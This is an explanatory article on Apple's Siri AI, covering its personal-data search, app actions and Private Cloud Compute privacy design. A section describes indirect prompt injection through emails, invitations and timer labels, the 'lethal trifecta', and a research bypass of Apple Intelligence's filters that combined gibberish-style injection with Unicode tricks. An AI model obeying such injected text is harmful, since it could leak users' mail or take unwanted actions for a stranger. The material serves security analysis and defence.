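The search always runs on the device, but the model that processes the results may run on a server. Apple says the Spotlight index works "entirely on device", while the orchestrator can pass harder requests to Private Cloud Compute. The promise that the index never leaves the phone therefore doesn't cover every email a search finds, because a server model can't answer a question about an email without the relevant text.

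Apple has not said which model handles a simple lookup like finding the hotel number. The on-device model seems good enough for this, since extracting details from text is one of its strengths.

Siri answers in text or speech, and the user can ask a follow-up question, such as when check-in begins. The answer may take a moment. In *Big Apple Intelligence updates*, appletreats noted that Apple ran its June demonstrations on real software, with noticeable delays between request and response. According to Apple, a feature named Call Context can also show information without being asked, such as a confirmation code from Mail when the user calls an airline.

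### Why other companies' apps may be invisible

iOS normally keeps each app's data closed off from other software. If the booking exists only in the hotel chain's app, Siri AI can't find it unless the app's developer has added it to the index.

According to Apple's *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas* (2026), developers must describe each item, such as a message or an event, as an "app entity", a record of what the item is, how to identify it and which properties matter. They then match the entity to a schema, Apple's ready-made template for a common type of content, and add it to the index. An engineer said in Apple's question-and-answer session that adding an item makes it available "to the system alone", so other apps cannot read it.

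The engineers said that developers need a schema for the new Siri AI integration, but some content doesn't fit any schema. The developer who raised the subject pointed out that Apple has no schema for finance. In the forum thread *IndexedEntities and Siri AI*, a developer whose app manages information about buildings complained of having "wasted a lot of time" preparing content that Siri then couldn't use.

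As a fallback for such apps, Siri can open the app and enter the user's words in its search function. The hotel guest would then see a list of bookings but would still have to find the number.

Some data is too large to index, changes too often, or stays on a company's server. A music service, for example, might index a user's playlists but not its millions of songs. The app can search this unindexed data itself when Siri sends a request. In the simplest version, Siri passes on the user's words and the app looks for matches, but Apple says this method doesn't support search by meaning.

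Apps can also report what people do in them to the system, which keeps these reports in a temporary record. Apple's session on advanced features gives the example of someone who often messages a friend in one app. If the app reports this, Siri may later choose that app when the user asks to message the friend.

All of this takes work that only the developers can do, and many had not done it by the summer. MacStories' *Siri AI and Apple’s Trickle-Up Strategy* cited the lack of support for third-party apps in July as one reason its writer couldn't rely on the assistant. Users can reduce Siri's access further by blocking Siri and Search from specific apps, and MacRumors published instructions for doing so in November.

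### What Siri AI can see on the screen

Siri AI can also use what is on the user's screen, which Apple calls onscreen awareness. If the hotel's email is open, the user can ask "What time is check-in?" without naming the hotel. This may help while indexing is unfinished, because the text is already on the screen.

Without help from the app, however, Siri can use only the text visible on the screen. In Apple's example, a user is looking at an album in a music app. Siri can read the track titles but can't play the tracks, and it may be unable to name the artist if the name isn't on the screen.

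Developers can fix this by linking each part of the screen to the matching app entity. Siri can then get the artist from the entity's properties and act on a request such as "play the third one". For lists, the link can also cover items the user selected and then scrolled out of view.

### Where the search goes wrong

The most troublesome failures are the items that the search misses. In *Last Week on My Mac* (2026), Howard Oakley, who writes about the Mac for The Eclectic Light Company, expects search by meaning to impress people with results they never thought to look for, but warns that "it's going to prove harder to assess those that it misses". If Siri AI can't find a hotel booking, the user can't tell whether the booking doesn't exist, the phone hasn't indexed it yet, or the hotel's app never shared it.

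Users had this problem during the beta. In the forum post *Indexing won't finish*, one user described incomplete search results even after several restarts and a long time on power and Wi-Fi. A corrupt index can also be hard to repair. The blog post *Spotlight*, published in April before iOS 27, criticized the iPhone for having no button to rebuild one.

Matching by meaning also makes wrong results more likely. Oakley compares it to a thesaurus because it broadens a search beyond the exact words. A question about "my hotel" could match last year's booking email as well as next week's, and both contain a number that looks valid.

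Recency should help here. In a July update to *Golden Gate Spotlight* (2026), a post on Michael Tsai's blog, Oakley reports that Spotlight on macOS 27 includes a "freshness" score when it ranks results. But the newest email isn't always the right one. For example, someone who has just booked a hotel for December may be asking about the hotel they are staying at now.

Spotlight's record also gives little reason for confidence. Tsai's post quotes a user who says it fails "the VAST majority of the time" on simple file searches, although another found the new version much faster than the previous one.

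Old data causes errors even when the search works. Apple tells developers to update the index whenever important details change and to delete entries when users remove the content. If a hotel's app doesn't update the index after a guest changes rooms or dates, Siri AI can present the old details as current. In *Spotlight semantic index & entity schemas*, a forum post from June, a developer asked Apple how quickly the index catches up and how many updates an app can send before the system slows it down. Apple's sessions on adding app content give no figures for either.

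Some early results were encouraging. Cult of Mac's tester repeated the three biggest demonstrations from Apple's keynote with personal data, and nearly all the attempts worked as well as Apple's had. The Wired tester asked what to do that day, and Siri AI found plans that friends had discussed in recent messages but never settled. Both tests used the June beta and involved few requests, so they are weak evidence of how often the search fails on ordinary questions.

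In its session on the search tool, Apple recommends that developers write a set of test questions, list the items each search should find, and count how many of those items the answer draws on. Apple has not published such a figure for Siri AI.

### How much of this data rivals can reach

The market research firm IDC considers personal context "a unique advantage" for Apple. IDC argues in *WWDC 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT and Claude are collecting information about their users now, whereas "Apple has that data going back many years." Josh Clark, a designer who has co-written a book on interfaces that use AI, thinks ChatGPT and Claude can't easily get the same context because Apple has built Siri into the operating system.

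IDC's wording is a little misleading. Users have the data, and Apple designed the index so that the company cannot read it. But Apple controls the software that can search all of that data by default.

Years of history also give Siri AI less of an advantage than it seems, because ChatGPT and Claude can connect to a user's mail, calendar and files if the user allows it. Someone who connects a ten-year-old mail account makes ten years of mail available at once, so it hardly matters that the assistant is new. Apple's hotel example illustrates its advantage poorly, because the number is in an email that a rival with access to the mailbox could also find.

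Apple's other example, a restaurant that a friend recommended in a message, shows Siri's advantage over rival assistants much better. iPhone apps have no general way to read the owner's history in Messages, and they can't normally see what is on the screen in another app. A rival can still get some of this information if the user pastes in the text or shares a screenshot, but the user has to find the message first, which is what they wanted the assistant to do.

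Photos fall in between. An app can ask for access to the photo library, and many people also keep a copy of their pictures with Google.

The chatbots also have personal data that Siri AI lacks. ChatGPT and Claude can remember past chats, in which some users have spent years describing their work, health or family. An email archive may show that someone booked a hotel, but a chat is more likely to explain why they chose it. Siri AI's July beta didn't store preferences, so a vegan had to mention their diet in every recipe request. The October update let it recall earlier conversations, but most users have only a few months of them.

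Siri AI has no automatic lead with data outside Apple's own apps. It can reach work documents, bank records and chats in other messaging services only if the companies that run those apps cooperate. ChatGPT and Claude have a similar problem, since they need a connection to each service. Axios' *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late* (2026) noted in June that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already moving on to tools that search through complex collections of files, use apps and handle tasks at work. Important work files are often on a company's servers, and these rivals may well have better access to them than an iPhone does.

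Google is Apple's most serious competitor in searching personal data. It already stores the mail, calendars and photos of many iPhone owners, so its assistant can search them without connecting to another company or waiting for a phone to build an index. In late November 2026, MacRumors reported that Google Search was also getting access to Wallet, and later to Drive, Google's file storage service. If an iPhone owner uses Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Photos, Google may hold more of the data an assistant needs than Apple's own apps do.

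Apple's advantage is therefore strongest in Messages and on the screen. Elsewhere the advantage is mostly convenience, which matters a lot when users would otherwise have to connect several accounts and decide how far to trust another company with each. Its exclusive access depends on Apple's control over what other assistants can read on its devices. Apple told reporters in June that EU law would force it to give rivals the same deep access, according to Scientific American, and it kept Siri AI off iPhones in the EU.

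## How Siri AI acts inside apps, and how it could be misled

Siri AI can find a hotel booking just by reading, but it has to operate an app to text the confirmation number to a friend. Apple asks developers to declare in advance what their apps can do, so the language model can pick from a list of known operations instead of navigating an app's buttons and menus.

### How an app declares an action

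Developers use App Intents, Apple's framework for connecting apps to the system, to describe what each operation does, which inputs it needs and when it is safe to run. Sending a message, for example, needs a recipient and some text. They also write the code that carries out the operation, but don't have to predict how people will phrase a request, because Siri's language model turns the user's words into the inputs.

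In the September release of iOS 27, an action also has to match a schema, a ready-made template that apps use to describe their content. According to Apple's *Secure your app*, a session from the June conference, the match adds the action to Siri's toolbox, the list of actions the model can call. Apple publicly calls this list the App Toolbox and says it works entirely on the device. The model that reads the list may still run on a server, since Apple uses its largest model for tasks that need several tools.

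In another session, Apple demonstrates the process with a sample messaging app called UnicornChat. An engineer asks Siri to send a contact named Glow a question about movies. Siri finds Glow among the app's contacts, fills in the text and sends the message without opening the app. If a request leaves out a required detail, such as the recipient, the schema lets Siri ask for it. The developer must also add an action for drafting messages, which Siri uses when the user has to check a message before it goes out. Without that action, Apple's programming tool won't build the app.

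The system orchestrator combines actions from different apps, which cannot call each other's actions directly. Content moves between apps only in formats that their developers have chosen to export or accept.

### From a recipe on the screen to a note

Suppose a user has a recipe open in a cooking app and says, "Save this to my notes." Apple gave a similar example in June but did not publish the steps behind it. Its developer sessions suggest that they are roughly these:

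1. Siri works out what "this" refers to. It gets the whole recipe if the cooking app has linked the page to a recipe entity, and otherwise only the part on the screen.
2. The model looks through the toolbox and picks the Notes action that creates a note.
3. The model fills in the title and the text, which the cooking app supplies in a form that Notes accepts.
4. The system estimates the risk of the action and asks the user to confirm if the risk is high.
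5. Notes creates the note and returns it to the system, so the user can refer to it in the next request.

Creating a note doesn't delete or send anything, so Siri would probably save the recipe without asking for confirmation. If the user then said, "Send it to everyone coming on Saturday," Siri would be more likely to ask, because the recipe would leave the phone. That isn't certain, though, since the engineer in the UnicornChat demonstration doesn't mention a confirmation.

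Apple's engineers gave clearer examples in their question-and-answer session. They said Apple would want Siri to get confirmation before sending someone money. Siri might delete a private calendar event without asking, but ask before deleting one shared with other people.

### What worked in September

Siri AI could act in only some kinds of apps at release. In the MacStories article *Siri AI’s Evolution Is Both Surprising and Obvious*, Viticci (2026) describes "a limited subset of app domains", the groups into which Apple sorts its schemas. Apple's engineers mention domains including messages, mail, photos, calendars and reminders. In June, Apple had announced actions including drafting an email from scratch and editing and sharing a set of photos.

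The technology writer David Pogue tried 125 requests on Siri AI. Three days after the release, 9to5Mac described the trial in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone* (Christoffel, 2026). The headline suggests that most requests worked, but it doesn't separate actions inside apps from ordinary questions.

Developers of apps outside the supported domains had weaker options. They could attach an action to a fixed phrase, much as with the old Siri, or fall back on the app's own search. A user who asks Siri to order a bicycle from a marketplace app, one of Apple's examples, still has to choose the bicycle and pay for it.

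The first working examples from other companies were modest. In July, 9to5Mac reported that Siri in the third developer beta could, after asking permission, read an electric car's remaining battery charge from Ford's app and from Tessie, an unofficial app for Tesla owners. Tesla's official app did not seem to work, and one of the site's writers had no success with another electric car. There seems to be no public list of the apps that have added support since.

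### Apple drops its own restriction

In June, a developer asked Apple's engineers why they had chosen fixed schemas when GPT and Claude could use "skills", plain text files that explain how to do something. The engineers answered that schemas make Siri behave the same way in every messaging app, include security checks, and let Apple handle translation into other languages.

Less than five months later, on November 3, Apple adopted skills and stopped requiring schemas. Tsai (2026), in *Siri AI Open to “All” Developers*, quotes the announcement of a developer preview in the test version of iOS 27.3. Siri AI can now carry out any action a developer has built with App Intents, such as booking a table or checking on a delivery. It can also find any content in the Spotlight index, even if it fits no schema. Apple has begun adding the new abilities to 15 of its own apps, so a user can, for example,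 ask Siri to archive files that nobody has opened for a year.

A skill lists which actions Siri should use for a complicated request, in what order, and what it should avoid. Viticci found in the beta's code that the model first receives only the names and short descriptions of the available skills and loads the full instructions when it needs them, which saves space in the prompt.

Users will also have to name the app less often. 9to5Mac's Benjamin Mayo, whom Tsai quotes, gives the example of someone with a ride in progress who asks Siri to change the address. Siri can identify the app because the ride is already showing on the phone.

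Most of the developers in Tsai's post were pleased. Greg Pierce had not expected such a change before Apple's next June conference. Jordan Morgan wrote that developers previously had to "squeeze our apps into boxes Apple picked".

iPhone owners will have to wait for the results. Developers can test their integrations internally now, but Apple will not accept them in the App Store until spring, according to Levytam (2026), in *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers*. In early December, then, outside apps can offer the public only actions that match one of the original schemas. An app that books tables may work well with Siri on its developer's phone and not at all on a customer's.

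### Why it is not yet much of an agent

Federico Viticci spent his first weeks with the beta trying to use Siri AI in place of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In July he concluded in MacStories that this was the wrong approach and that the first version "can't be considered an 'agent'". He warned that anyone expecting an Apple equivalent of ChatGPT Work or Claude Cowork, the agent products of OpenAI and Anthropic, would be disappointed.

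Siri AI is an agent, loosely defined, since it can find a recipe in one app and save it in another. In its code, Apple calls the part that plans actions the "agentic planner". Viticci's objection is about how much work a user can hand over.

The clearest difference is task length. Viticci says people use ChatGPT Work and Claude Cowork for long-running jobs and deep research. His examples of what Siri AI does well are much shorter, such as setting several timers with one command or summarizing notifications.

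Long tasks also depend more on the quality of the model. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes, it will complete a three-step errand 86% of the time but a 20-step task only 36% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because real agents can often notice and fix their errors. But the same effect might make Apple's models, which Viticci thought felt two years old, good enough for errands but poorly suited to work that takes an afternoon.

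Siri AI can operate functions across the whole iPhone, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic don't control an operating system. Viticci called their assistants "extremely intelligent inside their own apps" and Siri "intelligent *enough*" for routine tasks across the device. But Siri's rivals were providing the tools for research and work with large collections of files. The November preview should narrow this gap if enough developers take part.

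Siri AI also works less independently. In Apple's examples, the user makes a request and stays nearby to answer questions or approve a risky step. An assistant that often stops for approval is hard to use for long-running tasks, which are useful mainly because the user can do something else in the meantime. Viticci thought Siri might become more proactive in the future, but not this year.

Apple's management seems to want that as well. Chawake (2026) reports in *Apple CEO reportedly wants an agentic Siri, and he wants it fast* that John Ternus, Apple's chief executive, is pressing engineers to speed up the company's AI plans, and that an agentic Siri could arrive as early as 2027. If the report is right, the November changes have not yet produced the agent Ternus wants.

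### When a stranger's text becomes an instruction

A language model receives the user's request and the material it needs to answer as one stream of text. If Siri AI summarizes an email, the model receives the sender's words along with the user's. As Scientific American explains, the model may treat a sentence in the email as a command. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The attacker only needs to put text where the assistant will read it, such as in an email, a shared document or a calendar invitation, and doesn't need the user's password or phone.

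Apple describes two ways an injection can change what an assistant does. In the first, the assistant performs the action the user wanted but with the wrong details, for example by sending the attacker a message meant for the user's mother. In the second, it performs a different action, for example by sending an email's contents to an outsider when the user asked for a summary of the email.

The programmer Simon Willison calls the most dangerous conditions for such attacks the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from untrusted sources, and a way to send information out. Siri AI has all three. Apple extends the last condition to any action with side effects, since a deleted photo or an unwanted purchase also does harm.

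Apple could remove the danger by dropping any one of the three, but each is part of what it is selling. Without private data, Siri couldn't find the hotel booking, and without incoming mail and messages, there would be little worth finding. If it couldn't send anything, it would only be a search tool. ChatGPT and Claude carry the same risk when a user connects a mailbox and lets them act. Siri AI's exposure is unusually broad because Apple has built the combination into the phone.

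The problem may have contributed to the delay of the new Siri. When Apple postponed it in 2025, Willison wrote in *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features* that he had "a hunch that this delay might relate to security". Apple later said it was because it had to rebuild Siri from the ground up. Both could be true, but no evidence has confirmed Willison's guess.

### Confirmations and locked screens

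Apple's main safeguard runs outside the language model and estimates the risk of each action before it runs. The estimate depends on the kind of action and what is happening on the device then. Deleting things, sending data out and changing shared content all raise it. If the risk is high enough, the user has to confirm the action, and if the user declines, the app never receives the request.

Whether an action is safe depends on the situation, and even one that looks harmless can help an attacker. Apple gives the example of a timer with a text label. An injected instruction could end up in the label, and the model would read it again when the user later asked which timers were running.

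Another safeguard limits what someone else can do with a locked phone. Siri can respond from the lock screen, so Apple requires the owner to unlock the device before sensitive actions. Each schema sets a minimum level of protection, which developers can raise but not lower. This stops a thief from using Siri for those actions, but it doesn't protect against a malicious email that Siri reads while the owner is using the phone.

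Apple also recommends that developers mark untrusted text with special tags before the model sees it and remove sensitive details that the model doesn't need. The tags are the weaker measure because they depend on the model following them, and an attacker can write text intended to cancel their effect. Apple's engineers say they used some of the session's methods in Siri AI, but they haven't said which ones.

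This weakness is more serious when many people use the assistant. If a defense blocks 99% of injections and an attacker's email reaches a million people whose assistants read it, the attack would still succeed 10,000 times. Apple therefore advises developers to start with fixed checks, whose guarantees are easier to verify, and then add measures such as tagging.

Confirmations protect the user only if the system recognizes the risk and the user reads the request. Someone who approves ten harmless actions a day may approve the eleventh without noticing that the recipient is wrong. Confirmations also don't help if the injection changes only Siri's answer, because there is no action to confirm. For example, a fraudulent email could lead Siri to read out a false phone number for a bank, which the user might then call.

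Users can lower the risk by giving Siri less to read, though this makes the assistant less useful. Four days after the release, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, published instructions in *How to Limit What Apple’s New Siri AI Can Access* (Klosowski, 2026).

Apple does not claim to have solved the problem. Its engineers call indirect prompt injection "an active research area" and advise developers to work out how exposed their apps are and reduce the risk. Apple has also argued against opening these functions to rivals in the EU, citing the danger of hijacked assistants.

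### What researchers have broken so far

No published attack on Siri AI seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The closest evidence comes from the previous generation of Apple Intelligence. RSAC Research, part of the organization that runs a large annual security conference, tried to bypass both the filters around Apple's on-device model and the model's own guardrails. According to SecurityWeek, the team combined two techniques, one of them a known form of prompt injection that uses text resembling gibberish. Fox News reported that the other relied on tricks with Unicode, the standard computers use to represent characters.

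The attack succeeded in 76 of 100 tests. RSAC told Apple about it on October 15, 2025, and says that Apple strengthened the protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4. Apple has not described the changes publicly, so it is hard to judge how far the success rate fell. AppleInsider noted that an attacker would need only the normal way apps send text to the model, but that there was no sign of anyone using the method outside the research.

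In the test, Apple's filters failed about three times in four against people who were trying to defeat them. This is weaker evidence of the danger to a Siri AI user today, because the researchers tested an older model and bypassing the filters is only part of an attack. To make Siri send someone's mail to a stranger, an attacker would also have to get Siri to read the malicious text, lead the model to choose an action that sends the mail, and either avoid the confirmation step or have the user approve it. No outside test has measured how often the newer safeguards would stop such an attack.

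The lack of a published attack on Siri AI is only mildly reassuring. The assistant had been on general release for less than three months, and few third-party apps offered actions it could perform. Both conditions will change when Apple opens the App Store to custom actions in the spring.

Custom actions also weaken one of Apple's arguments for schemas. In the June design, the schema supplied the risk information, so Apple had decided in advance that deleting a photo was destructive. A custom action has no schema, and its developer may describe it badly or overlook a side effect. Apple's *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents*, an answer on its developer forum, says developers can set confirmations and unlocking rules themselves. Siri's safety will therefore depend partly on how carefully thousands of developers set them.

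## How requests sent to the cloud are kept private

Confirmations limit what Siri AI does with personal data on the phone, but they don't protect the emails, messages and photos it sends to a server to handle harder requests. To keep its promise that nobody but the user can read this material, Apple relies on Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the server system it introduced in 2024.

### Why ordinary encryption is not enough

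Most apps encrypt data on its way to a server, which stops anyone on the network from reading it. A messaging service such as Apple's iMessage can keep a message encrypted until it reaches the recipient, because the service only has to deliver it. A language model has to process the words themselves, so its server must decrypt the request first, and whoever runs the server could then copy it.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the 2024 post that introduced the system, describes how a cloud service can expose users' requests even when its operator means well. A software update might start recording requests by accident. An administrator repairing a server during an outage might copy users' data along with everything else, and criminals who steal that administrator's login would get the same access. The operator can promise to keep no records, but outsiders usually have no way to check.

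Private Cloud Compute (PCC) uses attestation to make part of Apple's privacy promise checkable. As a server starts, its security hardware calculates a short fingerprint of the software, called a measurement, which changes if anyone alters the software. The hardware signs the measurement with a key it never releases. Another computer can then use the signed measurement to check what the server is running before sending it anything.

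A related technique, confidential computing, protects data during processing. The hardware isolates a program from the rest of the machine and encrypts its memory, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Apple built the first PCC servers from its own chips and kept them in its own data centers. Confidential computing became important when Apple started using Google's data centers.

### The path of a request

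Apple's post and an independent study, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, describe the main steps:

1. The device collects single-use tokens in advance. Apple issues them with blind signatures, a method that lets its servers recognize a genuine token later without knowing which device received it.
2. A load balancer, which spreads work across the servers, suggests a small group that is likely to be free. It knows which model the request needs but not who is asking.
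3. The device checks each server's attestation against a public log of approved software and rejects any server whose software isn't listed.
4. The device encrypts the request so that only the approved servers in that group can open it.
5. The request passes through a relay run by another company. The relay sees the device's IP address, which identifies its internet connection, but can't read the request. It hides the address from Apple.
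6. A gateway checks the token. One server then decrypts the request, runs the model and returns the answer.
7. The server deletes the user's data.

The third step distinguishes PCC from an ordinary privacy policy, because if Apple put unlisted software on a server, iPhones would not send that server anything.

Dittmar and colleagues studied iOS 26.2 and macOS 15.5 and found that the device decides whether to use Private Cloud Compute (PCC) without telling the user, and that no setting restricts Apple Intelligence to local models. In their tests on a Mac, rewriting a text stayed on the device, while summarizing an email on request used PCC. According to Apple's privacy notice, users can turn on a log under "Apple Intelligence & PCC Report" in the privacy settings and later export a file of the requests that left the device.

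### Five requirements

Apple designed PCC around five requirements, which it says also apply in Google's data centers.

The first is stateless computation, which means a server may use personal data only to answer the request and must keep none of it afterward, even in error logs. On Apple's servers, the software that runs the model deletes the data when it finishes, and the system periodically clears the memory that software used in case any data remains. Each server also encrypts its storage with a random key that it discards at every restart, which makes any leftover files unreadable.

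Apple's second requirement, which it calls enforceable guarantees, is that technical limits must protect the data, without relying on staff to follow rules. Load balancers, for example, are too complicated for Apple to easily prove what they do with data during a repair, so PCC never gives them the keys to decrypt requests.

The third, no privileged runtime access, rules out special access for Apple's own engineers. PCC servers have no remote command line or debugging tools, and they can send out only measurements and log entries Apple specified in advance. This makes outages harder to fix, but an administrator with full access would undermine the rest of the design.

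The fourth requirement, non-targetability, means that even an attacker who breaks into a server shouldn't be able to steer a chosen person's requests to it. Spying on one person would therefore require breaking into much of the system. Suppose an attacker controls one server in 10,000 and PCC picks servers at random. Someone who sends 20 requests a day would reach the compromised server about once every 16 months. These numbers are only an illustration, because Apple hasn't published the size of its fleet.

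The last requirement is verifiable transparency. Apple must publish the software so that researchers can examine it, and the device must be able to confirm that a server runs the same software. Apple records the software in a public log, where it can add entries but can't remove or change one without detection. Researchers may have to wait up to 90 days after a log entry for Apple to publish the software itself.

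### The move into Google's data centers

In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to hardware it doesn't own, the Nvidia-equipped servers in Google Cloud that run AFM 3 Cloud Pro. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, published on the day of the WWDC keynote, says the five requirements are unchanged but the technology used to meet them is new.

Cloud companies usually divide each physical computer into several virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. The host software that manages them can normally read everything inside. Intel's server processors have a feature called Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) that prevents this by encrypting a virtual machine's memory and isolating it from the host. Nvidia's chips protect the model's calculations in a similar way. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) explains that Google's Titan security chip checks that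 the hardware is genuine and that the machine has started with the right software.

Apple doesn't consider these protections sufficient. At an industry conference in June, its head of security engineering, Ivan Krstić, presented a four-level scale for the security of cloud AI. According to Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026), the lowest level depends on company policies, and the highest also requires defenses against tampered hardware and side-channel attacks, which work out secrets from indirect signs such as timing or memory traffic. Apple added several measures with these dangers in mind:

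- Apple and Google made the host software part of what PCC attests, and they developed it as open source. Researchers can therefore inspect the layer that Google would normally control alone.
- Apple keeps a ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in PCC. As with the software log, nobody can quietly change old entries. A machine that someone has slipped into the data center shouldn't appear in it.
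- Any component that could leak user data needs attestation from at least two independent vendors. Breaking or corrupting only one vendor's security technology shouldn't be enough to pass off a false machine as genuine.
- A separate virtual machine holds the attested keys and accepts no outside input. An attacker who takes over the software that first reads incoming requests therefore doesn't get the keys with it.

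Google can't replace the PCC software with its own version, because iPhones will trust only software that Apple has signed.

### What Google can see

Google owns the machines and runs the network around them, so it can presumably see when encrypted requests arrive, how large they are and how busy the chips are. By design, it can't read the request, the answer or any personal data sent along. It also shouldn't learn who is asking, since the relay hides the IP address and the token contains no name. An email in the request may well contain the user's name, but only the software inside the protected virtual machine should process it unencrypted.

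In InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time*, systems architect Jonathan Sandhu asks what happens if Google has to comply with a government demand that wouldn't apply to Apple. If the design works, Google can't decrypt the text of users' requests, so it couldn't hand over a readable copy. A government would have to make Google tamper with the machines or make Apple approve software that spies on users. Approving such software would leave a permanent entry in the public log, though outsiders might not realize what the software did.

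In July, Apple introduced a permission message that makes the arrangement less clear. 9to5Mac's *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* reported that iOS 26 and iOS 27 now show it before certain AI features use Google's servers. MacDailyNews' *Apple intros permission popup for AI features sending data to Google Cloud* (2026) gives examples, such as generating shapes in Apple's office apps and its drawing app Freeform, but doesn't mention Siri AI. It adds that Google is not allowed to train its models on the data or retain it long-term. Such a rule would be unnecessary if Google could never read the data, so these features may work under a weaker arrangement than PCC. But MacDailyNews describes the features as part of PCC, so the wording may just be imprecise.

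### What researchers have been able to check

Apple lets outsiders inspect PCC more than cloud companies usually do. It publishes the software and offers a Virtual Research Environment, which runs a slightly modified copy of a PCC server on a Mac. It has also released the source code of some key parts, including the program that checks attestations. SecurityWeek reported that Apple pays $50,000 to $1 million to people who find serious flaws.

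Dittmar and colleagues reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices and confirmed that it uses the published PCC protocol. They also built their own chat program to send questions to PCC, and found no sign that earlier questions influenced later answers. This is consistent with Apple's promise to delete requests but can't prove that Apple does so, since a server could store a request without ever using it.

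Tests showed that the tokens differed from Apple's description in several ways. One "single-use" token worked between two and five times. Tokens from one Mac worked on another, even though Apple's documentation described a check that should have prevented this. The servers also skipped a signature check that appears in the published source code.

None of these flaws exposed the text of a request. Another flaw affected privacy more directly, because information sent with a request could reveal which requests came from the same device. Only the server processing the request received all the information needed to link them, which limits the danger. Apple thanked the researchers and clarified its documentation, but didn't change the protocol or the checks. The skipped signature check is more troubling for anyone relying on Apple's openness, because reading the source code would have misled them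 about what the servers did.

A more serious flaw became public in July. In Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), the security company's founder, Drinor Selmanaj, describes a mistake in the program that prepares a PCC server as it starts. The program unpacks software archives without checking the file names inside them. A name containing "..", which means "go up one folder", could place a file almost anywhere on the server, with full administrator rights. A function meant to check the configuration was empty in the published code, and a check that compares an archive with its expected fingerprint was optional.

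Selmanaj used the flaw to redirect the server's telemetry, technical data about its work, to a computer he controlled. Apple paid him $150,000, as Amir (2026), in *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability*, also reported. The attack required control over a server's configuration, so an ordinary user couldn't have carried it out over the internet. Selmanaj demonstrated it in the research environment, not on a live server. He found the flaw because Apple had given outsiders a copy of the software to examine, which counts in favor of the design. But the faulty program was part of Apple's own software. A device can check the public log to confirm that Apple has approved a server's software, but approved software may still contain serious mistakes.

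### What attestation cannot prove

Approved software could also be designed to keep data. Husain and Nguyen (2026) tested this possibility with a simplified imitation of PCC in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, a study of Apple Reference Image. This system for proving that a photo is genuine sends the original picture to PCC for processing. The same concern applies to an email that Siri AI sends to PCC.

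The researchers wrote two server programs that processed photos the same way and put both on the list of approved software. One kept nothing, while the other secretly stored part of a gradient, the adjustments that training on an example would make to a model's parameters. Both programs passed every check and returned identical pictures for 27 photos.

The stored numbers looked like ordinary training data but contained a small copy of the photo. In the simple model they used, the adjustment to a weight W in the first layer equals the adjustment to a second parameter, the bias b, multiplied by the matching input value x:

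∇W = ∇b · x

Dividing the stored numbers therefore recovers the input: x = ∇W / ∇b, as long as ∇b isn't zero. A 64-by-64-pixel color image has 12,288 values, which take up 48 KB at four bytes each. The researchers recovered all 27 images of this size almost perfectly.

They don't claim that Apple does this, and hiding was easy in their test because they approved both programs themselves. Apple would have to publish the program, and a researcher might find the hidden code. That risk is a real deterrent, but it is weaker than a mathematical guarantee. Apple has released only part of the source code, and Dittmar and colleagues note that outsiders can't rebuild the published programs from it to confirm that the two match. Users who don't inspect the software themselves are therefore trusting both Apple and the few specialists who do.

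Apple also pays for outside audits. The newest report listed on its certification page in July covers the year to April 30, 2026, a period that ended before Apple announced the move to Google Cloud. The auditors examined how Apple sets up and verifies its servers but gave no opinion on its AI services.

### Physical attacks on the chips

Before Apple announced the move, researchers had broken some of the chip protections that PCC uses at Google. In October 2025, a team from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology published TEE.fail, an attack on Intel's and AMD's confidential computing. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker places a device between the processor and its memory to record the traffic.

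The memory traffic is encrypted, but if the same value produces the same encrypted text each time, an attacker can gradually build a dictionary for translating the encrypted text back into values. The researchers used this weakness to extract the keys that Intel processors use for attestation. With those keys, they could also run AI work outside the protected area while passing the checks for Nvidia's confidential computing. They put the cost of the equipment at less than $1,000.

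The attack needs physical access to the server, so a hacker can't carry it out over the internet. Intel (2025) responded that the protection is still not designed to stop such physical attacks. Its statement lists 4th and 5th generation Xeon Scalable server processors and the newer Xeon 6. Apple has said that PCC uses Intel processors with TDX, but not which generation.

Apple's June post doesn't mention TEE.fail, but it says PCC does not "rely solely on confidential computing technologies" against attackers with privileged access outside the virtual machine. The extra measures should stop the simplest version of the attack, in which a criminal steals an Intel key and sets up a fake server elsewhere, because that server would still need to be listed in the hardware ledger and have attestation from a second vendor.

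Tampering with a genuine server inside Google's data center is harder to rule out, because that server is already in the ledger. Apple photographs the components of its own PCC servers in high resolution, fits the servers with a tamper switch and inspects them again on arrival, while an outside observer monitors the process. The June post doesn't describe a comparable inspection for the machines at Google. Non-targetability would still limit the damage, because the attacker would get requests from random users and would have to tamper with many servers to follow one person.

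Flaws in Intel's software are a separate risk. Some time after August 7, Google Cloud (2026) announced a vulnerability in the TDX firmware, the low-level software built into the processor, and said a fix was under way. The notice doesn't mention PCC. Apple's use of more than one vendor should help with this kind of problem, provided the vendors don't share the same weakness.

### The protections that came later

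Apple admitted in a June post that the Google part of PCC was unfinished, writing that the system would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" over the summer preview. It didn't say which protections were missing or when each would arrive. Testers who installed the public beta in July may therefore have sent personal data to servers without all the safeguards described above. The preview had ended by the September release, but Apple does not seem to have confirmed publicly that every protection is now working.

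Apple also promised to update its PCC Security Guide, the detailed technical description of the system, to cover Google Cloud by the end of 2026, but the update does not seem to have appeared by early December. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), an automated tracker of policy documents, detected changes to the guide in July, but they mainly expanded on PCC's general principles. In November, Husain and Nguyen still relied on the June post for their account of the Google servers.

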